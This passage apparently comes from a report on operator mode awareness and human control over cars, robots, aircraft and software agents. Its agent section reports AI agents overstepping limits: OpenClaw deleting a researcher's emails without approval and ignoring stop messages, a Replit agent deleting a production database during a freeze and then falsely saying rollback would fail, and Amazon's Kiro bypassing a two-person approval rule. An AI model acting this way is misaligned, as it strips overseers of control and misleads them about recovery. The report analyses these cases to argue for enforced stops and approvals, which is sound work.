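A system can also show uncertainty by sending an operator a question. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo driverless taxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says the car sent remote assistance the prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

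Unlike an amber triangle, the prompt showed why the system was uncertain and what the agent had to supply. The agent still gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. Four vehicles had already passed the bus by then, which could have made the signals look inactive, but this is speculation. The NTSB gave no reason for the answer and had not yet determined a probable cause.

The wrong "no" led the car to drive past children boarding a bus, when a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting for about a minute. It would make sense to require a second person to confirm a "no", or to keep the car stationary while its software still detects a stop arm.

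Better questions would not prevent every such incident, because a car that fails to recognise the signals may never send one. By January, Waymo cars had received at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that none of the events involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The company had already updated its software in November 2025. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began a recall query covering 2,895 of the company's cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read the filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted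 Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The query will assess whether the update was adequate and is not itself a finding that the update failed.

### Should the driver see it at all?

Some of the strongest objections to uncertainty displays come from experiments whose results favour them. In Kunze's experiment, drivers with the heartbeat display spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. They reported more effort than the control group and solved fewer search problems, even when the fog was light. They particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes, and drivers who own such a car might stop checking it.

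Touch cues may be less demanding. In *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), people played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car while vibrations conveyed information about the road and traffic. They answered more questions about their surroundings correctly than people without the vibrations, looked up less often, and seemed to play just as well. But the vibrations did not convey the system's uncertainty, and looking up less is an advantage only if the cues are accurate.

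A display that shows little doubt may also encourage drivers to look away. Helldin's drivers looked away for longer, and *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers with higher trust paid less attention to monitoring. Looking away may be acceptable in Level 3, where drivers are allowed to do other things. In Level 2 it undermines the supervision the system depends on, so a reassuring display is hard to justify there.

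The number of false alarms depends partly on where designers set the warning threshold. In the invented example, cutting the false warnings from 99 to 10 without missing any more failures would raise the chance of failure after a warning from 7.5% to 44%, giving drivers much more reason to respond. In practice, a stricter threshold usually means that more failures occur without a warning, and only better sensors or software can reduce both false alarms and missed failures.

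The hardest objection to answer is that a system's confidence may be poorly calibrated. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If it is right only 70% of the time, the display gives drivers false reassurance. Neither experiment shows how people cope with misleading confidence, because Kunze's heartbeat display always matched the fog, and Wang and colleagues left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading drivers.

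Manufacturers can compare a system's confidence with its actual record before showing it on a dashboard. They should do this separately for conditions such as night and heavy rain, because a good overall average can hide poor calibration in the conditions that matter most. Naming the cause of the uncertainty, such as "fog ahead", also helps because the driver can check it by looking through the windscreen, unlike a figure such as "82%". If the system is unsure about something three seconds away, the car should start slowing down itself, because a driver who has to notice a symbol, interpret it and find the hazard may not have time to brake.

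## Stopping and approving software agents

People who use a software agent need to know the same things about its state as the operators of cars and robots do. But they may have to approve dozens of actions in a single task, while the remote assistant in Michigan had one question to answer about one bus. Each approval can let the agent send a message, edit a file or run code.

A typical agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it. The model generates a description of an action, such as deleting a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text the model works from, and runs the model again. The user controls the agent through this program, which can hold back an action until the user approves it, or stop running the model. If the program carries out every action immediately, the user can only react afterwards.

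### What a stop can leave behind

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to email 500 customers about new prices and to update the shop's website. She notices a wrong price in the email and presses stop. The model stops generating and the screen stops changing, but other processes may still be running.

| What remains | In the shop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A command already running | A script keeps working through the mailing list | Ending the script itself |
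| Queued actions | Emails in the outbox go out a few minutes later | Emptying the outbox |
| Other agents | A second agent, which the first one started, is still changing the website | Stopping that agent too |
| Scheduled jobs | A reminder with the wrong price will go out on Monday | Deleting the scheduled job |
| Finished effects | 120 customers already have the email | Nothing, though a correction may limit the damage |

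Designers can make one stop button also end the script and the second agent, but the screen may look equally quiet if they haven't. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that users can't really see what "sub-agents", the helpers that an agent starts, are doing.

The same problem arises with spoken assistants. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of research on them, distinguishes stopping an assistant's speech from cancelling an action it has already started. A caller who interrupts an assistant during a booking may hear it fall silent and wrongly assume that it has cancelled the booking. Current tests give clearer evidence about whether the speech stops than about whether the action is cancelled.

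An agent that starts again also has to deal with its unfinished work. In an example from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a user changes the starting point while an agent is comparing walking and driving times on a map website. The agent has to correct the form it already filled in and recalculate the route, or its answer will describe the wrong journey.

Some agents' actions affect people who have no way to stop them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 reported incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In one from 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting users who had never dealt with the agent.

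### A typed "stop" and an enforced one

A user can try to stop an agent by typing "stop" or by pressing a button that interrupts it. The program running the agent treats a typed message as more text for the model, and may not pass it on until the current action has finished. The model then has to interpret the message, since "stop" could mean the current step or the whole task. The agent stops only if the model's next output contains no action. If the user presses the button, the program stops running the model or refuses to carry out its actions, whatever the model would have generated next.

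Unlike a machine's emergency stop, a typed request does not take priority over everything else. Users may not notice the difference, because the text box and the stop button are often side by side and both seem to work when all goes well. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, describes a user who asked for a change to a README file, a project's introductory document. The agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped them with an interrupt, then got the agent working on the README by repeating the request word for word.

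For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four could run autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all agents at once or withdraw them from service, so someone who wants to halt one faulty agent may hesitate because doing so would interrupt the others.

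Staufer and colleagues read documentation and sometimes tried demos, but did not test how the agents behaved. Some agents may therefore have a stop that isn't documented, and using a documented stop may not end everything the agent started. Companies may also have added controls since the study. But a user who consults the manual before an emergency will find the same gap the researchers found.

### The OpenClaw inbox

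In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it began deleting emails without waiting for her approval.

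Yue messaged the OpenClaw agent from her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept deleting her emails. She then stopped it at her computer. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*.

Yue evidently believed that the agent would wait for her approval and that she could stop it from her phone, but the software does not appear to have enforced either. Her instruction to wait was part of the text the model worked from. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to "compaction", in which the program condenses older parts of a long conversation because the model can handle only a limited amount of text. The instruction was apparently lost in the process. Compaction would also explain why the agent succeeded with the test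 inbox, which might have been too small to trigger it. It is less clear why her later messages failed.

The extent of the loss is uncertain. TechBriefly and Çıtak report more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent reportedly "tried to delete" her emails. It is also unclear how many she recovered, if any.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding service Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database.

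Lemkin expected the freeze to hold, but it too seems to have existed only as text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production (live) database and that this should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also announced a "planning-only" mode for discussing changes without risking live code, according to Fortune (2025). These measures suggest that the software had let the agent reach the live database during a declared freeze.

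The agent's output then misled Lemkin about whether he could undo the damage, stating that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. According to LatestLY, he later posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but both report that he got the data back.

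The agent also produced an apology saying it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can generate a convincing explanation without any record of the cause, and this one had already produced a false statement about the rollback. Users who need to know whether an action can be undone should check the product's documentation or list of saved versions before relying on the agent's answer.

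### Approving one action or a whole session

In both cases, the users wanted to approve actions before they happened. Software can enforce this by holding back an action until the user answers a prompt, but the effect of the answer depends on how much it covers.

| What the user approves | What can then happen without another prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Nothing beyond that action | Delete this draft |
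| A class of actions | Any later action that fits the rule | Delete any file in the drafts folder |
| A whole session | Any action within the program's limits until the session ends | Delete, edit or send as the task requires |

Salerno and colleagues note that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-off approvals from broader ones that last for a session or longer. A user who clicks the broader option to dismiss a prompt may think they are approving only one request. Even a one-off approval can cover hundreds of steps if the approved command runs a script.

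Approving an agent's access is also different from approving everything it does with that access. One developer in the study gave an agent access to an entire workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too. The agent stayed within its permissions but went beyond the task. The program could enforce the workspace boundary, but the limit to one project was only in the request.

"Deny" is just as ambiguous. Another developer refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. The prompts eventually stopped but the work continued, and he felt that the agent had found a way around his refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, but he could not tell. Refusing a command that reads a password file could mean "don't use this command" or "don't do anything that needs my password". A program that blocks only the command leaves the agent free to get the password some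 other way.

### What users think they have agreed to

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey figure may be too high, since 62.6% of respondents also said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

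Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, and nobody tested whether respondents could predict what a particular approval would allow. But the answers are a reason not to treat a click on "allow" as proof that the user understood the request.

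*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on what people allowed when they could set rules in advance. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

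The rule-setters blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

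Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, although it sounds cautious. Half of the rule-setters approved at least one action of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. All three groups reported a high degree of control, although they were not equally protected. As with the drivers in Delft, people's sense of control was a poor guide to how well they used that control.

This does not prove that participants misunderstood the rules, because someone may know what "ask" does and still say yes. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The participants had nothing at stake and the groups differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the rule-setters approved more. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them.

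Neither study covered what people think happens to a running command or a scheduled job when they press stop. Direct evidence on this seems to be lacking.

### What the usage logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the program asked for approval before running commands or changing files, but users could set it to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

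Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, since a user who approves every step has less reason to interrupt. But the difference is modest, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

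When users interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found another motive among users of web agents, the fear of a mistake they cannot undo.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified both these actions and the reasons for interrupting, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying conversations.

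The logs record what users did, but not what they understood. Someone who turns on automatic approval may have judged the risk carefully or may just be tired of clicking. Anthropic recognises this fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a later option meant to reduce prompts. The usage figures may therefore not reflect the current product. Interruptions are just as hard to interpret, because a user who knows that a script is still running and one who believes that everything has stopped press the same key and produce the same log entry.

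## Testing understanding with models and experiments

Researchers can record what an operator does, says or looks at, but they cannot observe what the operator understands. Psychologists call such a hidden quantity a latent variable and infer it from manifest variables, which they can record. Plum and Shi know of no standard way to infer mode awareness in cars. Researchers commonly take correct behaviour as a sign that a driver was aware of the mode, and incorrect behaviour as a sign of confusion.

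### Right for the wrong reason

Plum and Shi draw the problem as a tree with four branches. Drivers with a correct mental model usually do what the mode requires, but some choose not to, such as a driver who knowingly texts in Level 2. Drivers with an incorrect model usually make a mode error, but some do the right thing by luck or because the interface prompted them. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks the car is monitoring the road may still hold the wheel because a chime sounds whenever they let go.

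Suppose that 80 of 100 drivers understand the active mode and 20 misunderstand it, and that 72 of the first group and 10 of the second behave correctly.

| | Behaves correctly | Behaves incorrectly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the mode | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Misunderstands the mode | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

A researcher who went by behaviour alone would wrongly count eight of the 100 drivers as confused and miss ten who were confused. These errors nearly cancel out, so the researcher's estimate that 18% of the drivers were confused would be close to the true 20%.

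Plum and Shi do not estimate the real proportions. They also treat understanding as a matter of degree, which a tree with only two starting points leaves out. They suggest combining several measures to rule out alternative explanations. Measuring behaviour that people would rarely show without understanding also helps. For example, a pilot is unlikely to select one particular autopilot mode at the right moment by luck, whereas many drivers hold the wheel out of habit.

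### Two diagrams side by side

Before recruiting participants, designers can check whether a plausible belief about a machine would ever mislead its operator. They draw one state diagram of the machine, showing its possible states and the events that move it between them, and another of the operator's mental model. They then apply the same events to both diagrams and look for a point where the two conflict.

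*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) includes a state diagram of a cruise control that had surprised Degani himself. One rainy night, he had set it to 40 mph in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 mph for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. He then took an exit and released the pedal, expecting to coast slowly round the curve at the end of the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again and the car surged into the junction, which was empty.

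The diagram showed that forgetting was only part of the problem, because the car had no indicator of whether a speed had been set. If a driver had switched on the cruise control without setting a speed, the car would keep slowing after the driver released the accelerator. If the driver had set a speed and then overridden it, the car would slow only to that speed. The switches were in the same position in both cases, so even a driver with a perfect mental model could predict what the car would do only by remembering whether they had set a speed, perhaps ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani hold that operators should not have to rely on memory for this. Cars now usually display the set speed, which removes this ambiguity.

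Degani later developed the approach with the control theorist Michael Heymann. In their version, the operator's diagram can be much simpler than the machine's, as long as it always distinguishes the conditions that matter for the task. For example, a driver needs to know whether the car will hold its speed, but not which computer is calculating the throttle setting.

Designers can compare diagrams by hand for a cruise control, but not for an airliner. According to a Boeing paper that Rosenkrans quotes, a typical airliner has about 25 modes, which cover thrust, direction and vertical flight. If these were divided almost evenly among the three, the aircraft could have 576 combinations of modes (8 × 8 × 9), before counting altitudes and speeds. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) showed how software could do the comparison. In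 model checking, a program searches every combination of states that the two diagrams can reach. When it finds a disagreement, it outputs the sequence of events that led to it.

### A worker who trusts a red light

The MiR250 mobile robot, with its two kinds of protective stop, is a good subject for this method. Suppose a worker believes that every stop lasts until someone presses a button. A simplified diagram of the robot needs three states:

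- **Driving.** If an object enters the protective field, the robot goes to a *field stop*. If the robot detects a fault, it goes to a *held stop*.
- **Field stop.** When the field has been clear for two seconds, the robot returns to *driving*.
- **Held stop.** When someone presses Restart, the robot returns to *driving*.

The worker's diagram has only two states, *driving* and *stopped*, and only a button press leads from *stopped* back to *driving*. The table shows what happens in both diagrams after a carton falls in front of the robot.

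| Event | Robot's actual state | State in the worker's model | Do they agree that it is stationary or moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Driving | Driving | Yes |
| The carton falls into the protective field | Field stop | Stopped | Yes |
| The worker takes the carton away and two seconds pass | Driving | Stopped | No |

The search finds a mismatch between the two diagrams after two events. The worker's belief was already wrong after the first event, but this had no visible effect while the robot stood still. If a fault had stopped the robot, the diagrams would have matched throughout, because the robot would have waited for the button.

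Rushby suggests using such a sequence to identify where designers should consider changing the machine, the training or the procedures. Training could add the missing state to the worker's mental model, but even then the worker could not tell from the red light which kind of stop the robot was in. Andre and Degani found the same problem in the cruise control.

The example leaves out much of the robot's behaviour, such as the muting of its protective fields, so searching these diagrams could not reveal a misunderstanding about muting.

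### Whose mental model?

Researchers can draw the machine's diagram from its specification, but they have to find out or assume what the operator believes. According to Rushby, human-factors experts can suggest a mental model, or researchers can derive one from training materials. A model derived from a manual represents what operators should have learned, which may differ from what they remember. Interviews come closer to what people believe, but different people give different answers. In the survey about overriding car automation, for example, drivers split almost evenly on several questions, so no single diagram could represent them all.

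An imperfect model is still useful because a belief one operator holds may well occur in others. Rushby has also argued that most reported surprises come from poor design rather than one operator's peculiar belief. If so, designers could find many of the problems by testing a few simple models.

In 1997, Nancy Leveson and colleagues proposed a method that depends less on knowing what the operator believes. They examined software specifications for features likely to confuse people, such as mode changes that no operator ordered. Rosenkrans describes similar work by NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics company Rockwell Collins on a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. Their partial analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and commands with unintended side effects. Researchers can use this method to find where pilots could be confused,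 but not to estimate how many would be.

There can also be too many combinations for the software to check. Researchers who modelled a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers found that their first models were too large for the model checker. They had to simplify the models, which changed what the project could achieve.

### What each experimental method distorts

Experiments can show how common a misunderstanding is and whether people act on it, but each method affects or overlooks part of what researchers want to measure.

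| Method | What researchers record | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What people say a mode does | The wording can suggest an answer, and people may not use what they know |
| Frozen simulation | What people can report when the displays go blank | People must answer from memory and may start preparing for the questions |
| Questions during the task | What people answer while working, and how quickly | The question tells people where to look |
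| Eye tracking | Where people look, when and for how long | People can look at something without noticing or understanding it |
| Unannounced mode change | Whether people notice and respond | People expect another one after the first |
| Hidden driver | How people behave in a car that seems to drive itself | The hidden driver may not behave as software would |

Questionnaires suit type 1 awareness, the knowledge of which modes exist and what they do. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) cites a survey by Seppelt and colleagues in which people could distinguish driver assistance from full automation but struggled with the levels in between. Questionnaires are much less useful for measuring type 2 awareness, because a person at a desk has no active mode to track. The airline pilots who knew the modes but could not apply that knowledge in flight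 would have done well on a questionnaire.

The best-known method that involves freezing a simulation is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in the 1980s. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions such as which mode is active or what the car is about to do. The experimenter can then compare the answers with the simulator's record. This is one of the few ways to detect an operator's false belief before it causes an error.

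A driver who can always glance at a mode indicator has little reason to remember what it shows, and may fail a question about it when the simulation is paused, despite being perfectly able to drive. After a few pauses, the driver may start checking the indicator just to be ready for the next question. Mumaw and Billman warn about this incentive in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, and recommend building the questions into normal work where possible, such as by having pilots tell each other what they notice and why they are acting.

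Researchers can ask questions during the task while the displays stay on and the work continues. A quick correct answer suggests that the person already knew or could find out easily. But someone who hears "Is the steering assistance on?" will probably look before answering, which corrects any mistaken belief the researcher wanted to record. Asking after the task avoids interrupting it, but people may have forgotten what they believed or remember it differently once they know what happened.

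In the Wizard of Oz method, used in the Gothenburg and San Francisco studies, a hidden human driver lets researchers test a car that engineers have not built yet. The hidden driver may anticipate hazards that software would miss, and may drive a little differently for each participant. Safety rules can also prevent the behaviour that researchers most want to observe. Participants in the Gothenburg study were told not to touch the brake in the more automated mode, so the study could not show how many would have tried to leave that mode by braking.

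### Pilots who looked and did nothing

Eye tracking can show whether a pilot looked at the mode display after it changed. This is more useful here than the share of a flight that pilots spend looking at each instrument, because an average cannot show whether a glance came in time. Even a well-timed glance is weak evidence that the pilot noticed the change. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can keep their eyes on the instruments while their thoughts wander or while they concentrate on a radio message. They cite an experiment in which viewers followed part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice a "gorilla" walking through it. Pilots can also detect a change with their peripheral vision, so the lack of a direct look does not show that they missed it.

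A study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, published in 2007, tested ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew the Boeing 747-400. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the method. The pilots made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator. The researchers gave them runway changes and new altitude restrictions, and several times made the display show an incorrect mode. They recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements, and tested their mental models afterwards.

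In one event, the aircraft was cruising in VNAV ALT, a mode that would keep it level past the point where it should begin to descend. A pilot who understood this would have changed to VNAV PTH, which follows the programmed descent. Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT indication but did not change the mode. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

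Eye tracking alone would have made those nine pilots look attentive, and a record of their actions alone could not have distinguished them from the seven others who failed. The difference affects the remedy, because a more noticeable indication might help a pilot who never looked at the mode, but one who saw "VNAV ALT" and did not realise what it implied needs a clearer label or better training. Even together, the two measures cannot fully explain the nine failures, since a pilot may look at a label without reading it or read it without knowing what it means. The test of mental models could help show which happened.

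Mumaw and Billman suggest that taking the right control action may be the "gold standard" for testing awareness, since it shows that the pilot noticed the problem, understood it and responded. Plum and Shi, however, argue that people can act correctly without understanding. Mumaw and Billman's argument is stronger in this case, because few pilots would change VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH by chance, but it would be much weaker for an action that a checklist requires anyway. Mumaw and Billman also recommend checking what the pilot understood.

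More generally, the study found that pilots monitored basic information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the automation's modes. They often failed to verify modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes. This is strong evidence that pilots can look at information without understanding it, but the team designed the events to be difficult, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights. The team had finished collecting data by February 2000.

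The Boeing estimate that 30–40% of mode changes go undetected comes from a 2004 paper by Daniel Boorman and Mumaw. Rosenkrans quotes the paper without giving the number of pilots or the definition of "undetected". A count of pilots who did not look at the display would leave out those who looked but did not understand, while a count of pilots who did not mention the change would include some who noticed and said nothing. Mumaw also worked on the 2007 study, so the estimate may come partly from the same flights and should not count as independent confirmation.

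Rosenkrans reports that in a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers made the vertical mode change without any command, while the display announced each change normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. This shows that a normal announcement is not always enough, but such a test can be unfair to knowledgeable pilots. Pilots decide when to check the display partly by when they expect a change, so those who correctly know that a mode should stay active have less reason to look. Designers learn more about everyday confusion by testing automatic changes that the real aircraft can make.

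### Less attention without less awareness

Researchers have sometimes treated a driver's gaze as a measure of mode awareness. Feldhütter, Härtwig and colleagues (2019), in *Effect on Mode Awareness When Changing from Conditionally to Partially Automated Driving*, combined gaze data with interviews. They expected drivers to lose track of their duties when the car changed from Level 3 to Level 2, because habits from the first mode would interfere with the second. If so, a short period of manual driving between the two should help.

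Feldhütter and colleagues studied drivers' visual attention in a simulator and obtained usable data from 45 drivers. They measured how much the drivers looked at areas relevant to driving and asked them about the experience. They concluded that visual attention in Level 2 declined because drivers came to rely too much on a very dependable system, not because they had lost awareness of the mode.

With eye tracking alone, researchers could easily have mistaken the same decline for mode confusion. The interviews make the other explanation more plausible, although drivers asked about the modes may work out afterwards what they should have known. Later accounts can easily miss this distinction too. Novakazi cites the experiment as finding that mode confusion is especially a problem in transitions, which is nearly the opposite of its stated conclusion. A carmaker that followed this reading might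 invest in a more prominent mode indicator that its drivers do not need.

### What 75% correct can hide

Suppose researchers freeze a simulation and ask drivers whether the steering assistance is active. It is on in half of the trials. Drivers answer "active" in 90% of the trials with it on and 40% of those with it off.

| | Driver answers "active" | Driver answers "not active" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance is on | 90% | 10% |
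| Assistance is off | 40% | 60% |

The drivers are right in 90% of the trials with the assistance on and 60% of those with it off, so their overall accuracy is 75%. But the important result is the 40% error rate with the assistance off, because a driver who thinks it is on may let the car drift out of its lane. A driver who makes the opposite mistake will steer unnecessarily.

Accuracy also depends on the share of trials in which the assistance is on. If it were on in 90% of them, the same drivers would be right 87% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6). Someone who always answered "active" without looking at the display would be right 90% of the time.

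Signal detection theory separates how well people can distinguish two states from their tendency to prefer one answer. The first is called sensitivity, or *d′*. To calculate it, researchers convert each percentage of "active" answers into a *z*-score, which is its position on a standard bell curve, and subtract one from the other:

*d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.5*

A *d′* of zero would mean that the answers were unrelated to the actual state. These drivers can tell the states apart moderately well, but they lean towards "active". Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, drivers with the same sensitivity and no such bias would make each mistake about 22% of the time, so the dangerous error would fall from 40% without any improvement in the display. A warning to assume that the assistance is off when in doubt might achieve some of this, but only a clearer display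 or better knowledge could reduce both errors at once. Researchers should therefore report both error rates as well as *d′*.

*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* uses the same theory but treats the need for the driver to act as the signal. It therefore calls the dangerous error a "miss", which would be a "false alarm" in the calculation above. Comparing studies requires checking which convention each one uses.

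The framework also covers how a driver came to hold a belief. It assigns one set of probabilities to changes between modes and another to what a driver believes in each mode. It divides cruise control without automatic steering into several cases, based on how the driver got there. Some drivers choose this mode, while others enter it by accident, because a lever pull did not register or because they turned the wheel believing this would switch everything off. The car may behave the same way in each case, but drivers who chose the mode are much more likely to know what the car is doing. An experiment that tests only deliberate changes would therefore underestimate confusion, and one that pools all the cases could hide which of them produce it.

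### How many people have to pass?

A company might test a display on 20 people, find that all 20 understand it, and claim that everyone does. The result supports a much weaker claim. If only 85% of all users would pass, the chance that 20 randomly chosen users would all pass is:

*0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039*

If 20 out of 20 users pass, the company can reject a true pass rate of 85% or less at the conventional 5% threshold, because a display with an 85% pass rate would get 20 out of 20 only about 4% of the time. It cannot reject a pass rate of 95%, because a display with that rate would get 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time. Doing so would take 59 passes out of 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Even then, as many as one user in 20 could misunderstand the display, which may be too many if the misunderstanding leads someone to reach under a robot.

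Requiring a perfect score also means that good displays often fail. A display that 99% of users understand has only about a 55% chance of getting 59 out of 59. The company could instead test 93 people and allow one failure. This gives the same protection against approving a display that 95% of users or fewer understand, and raises the good display's chance of passing to about 76%. But the company has to choose the rule before the test, because the calculation doesn't hold if it keeps adding participants until the results look better.

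These figures are also valid only if the participants are independent and represent the people who will use the machine. Fifty-nine engineers from the company that designed the light would be a large enough sample, but their results would reveal little about whether a lorry driver seeing the robot for the first time would understand the light.

### A test for one stop display

Suppose the designers of a warehouse robot like the MiR250 want to replace its single red signal with flashing amber when the robot can drive on by itself and steady red when it will wait for someone to press Restart. They need to know whether a person about to walk in front of the robot can predict what it will do.

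Designers of an autonomous robot should begin by interviewing about ten people who work near such robots, then compare each reported belief with the robot's state diagram. This might reveal, for example, that some workers think flashing amber means a low battery. The designers can fix such problems before a larger test, or at least make sure the test includes the situations where those beliefs would be dangerous.

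For the main test, the designers should recruit warehouse staff and visitors as separate groups, because a good result from trained staff could hide a poor one from visitors. Each person should receive only the instruction they would get in real life, which for a visitor may be none. The designers should randomly assign each person to either the old signal or the new one. Nobody should see both, because the contrast would help explain what the signals mean.

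The first encounter should come without warning, because it is the only one in which participants do not know what the test is about. On the way to another task, the participant finds the robot stopped with a carton in front of it, and is free to pick up the carton, walk around or ask for help. Researchers should lock out the robot's drive motors and leave only its lights working, so that no one gets hurt if the participant misunderstands what the robot will do. Cameras can record where the participant walks. An eye tracker could show whether they looked at the light, but wearing one might make them suspicious.

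The experimenter should then ask what the robot would do if the carton were gone and everyone stepped back, and why the person thinks so. An open question is better than a list of answers, which might suggest an idea the person had not considered. Asking for the reason helps to show when a correct prediction was only a guess. For example, someone who says "it will drive off, because robots always do" has predicted correctly without understanding the signal. If a person predicts correctly but still reaches in front of the robot, they have understood the signal and taken a risk.

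After that, each participant should judge several stops of both kinds in random order, without being told whether their answers are right. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting one two-way question right, but only about a 6% chance of getting four in a row. Participants should be able to answer "I don't know". That answer should not count as understanding, but it is much less dangerous than confidently and wrongly saying that the robot will stay still.

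Before the test, the designers should define a pass as four correct predictions with no dangerous error. They should also decide in advance whether each group that sees the new signal must achieve 59 passes out of 59 or at least 92 out of 93. They should report the two kinds of error separately and compare them with the results for the old signal. They should retest some participants several weeks later without reminding them what the colours mean, because a visitor may not return for months.

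## Testing understanding in real use

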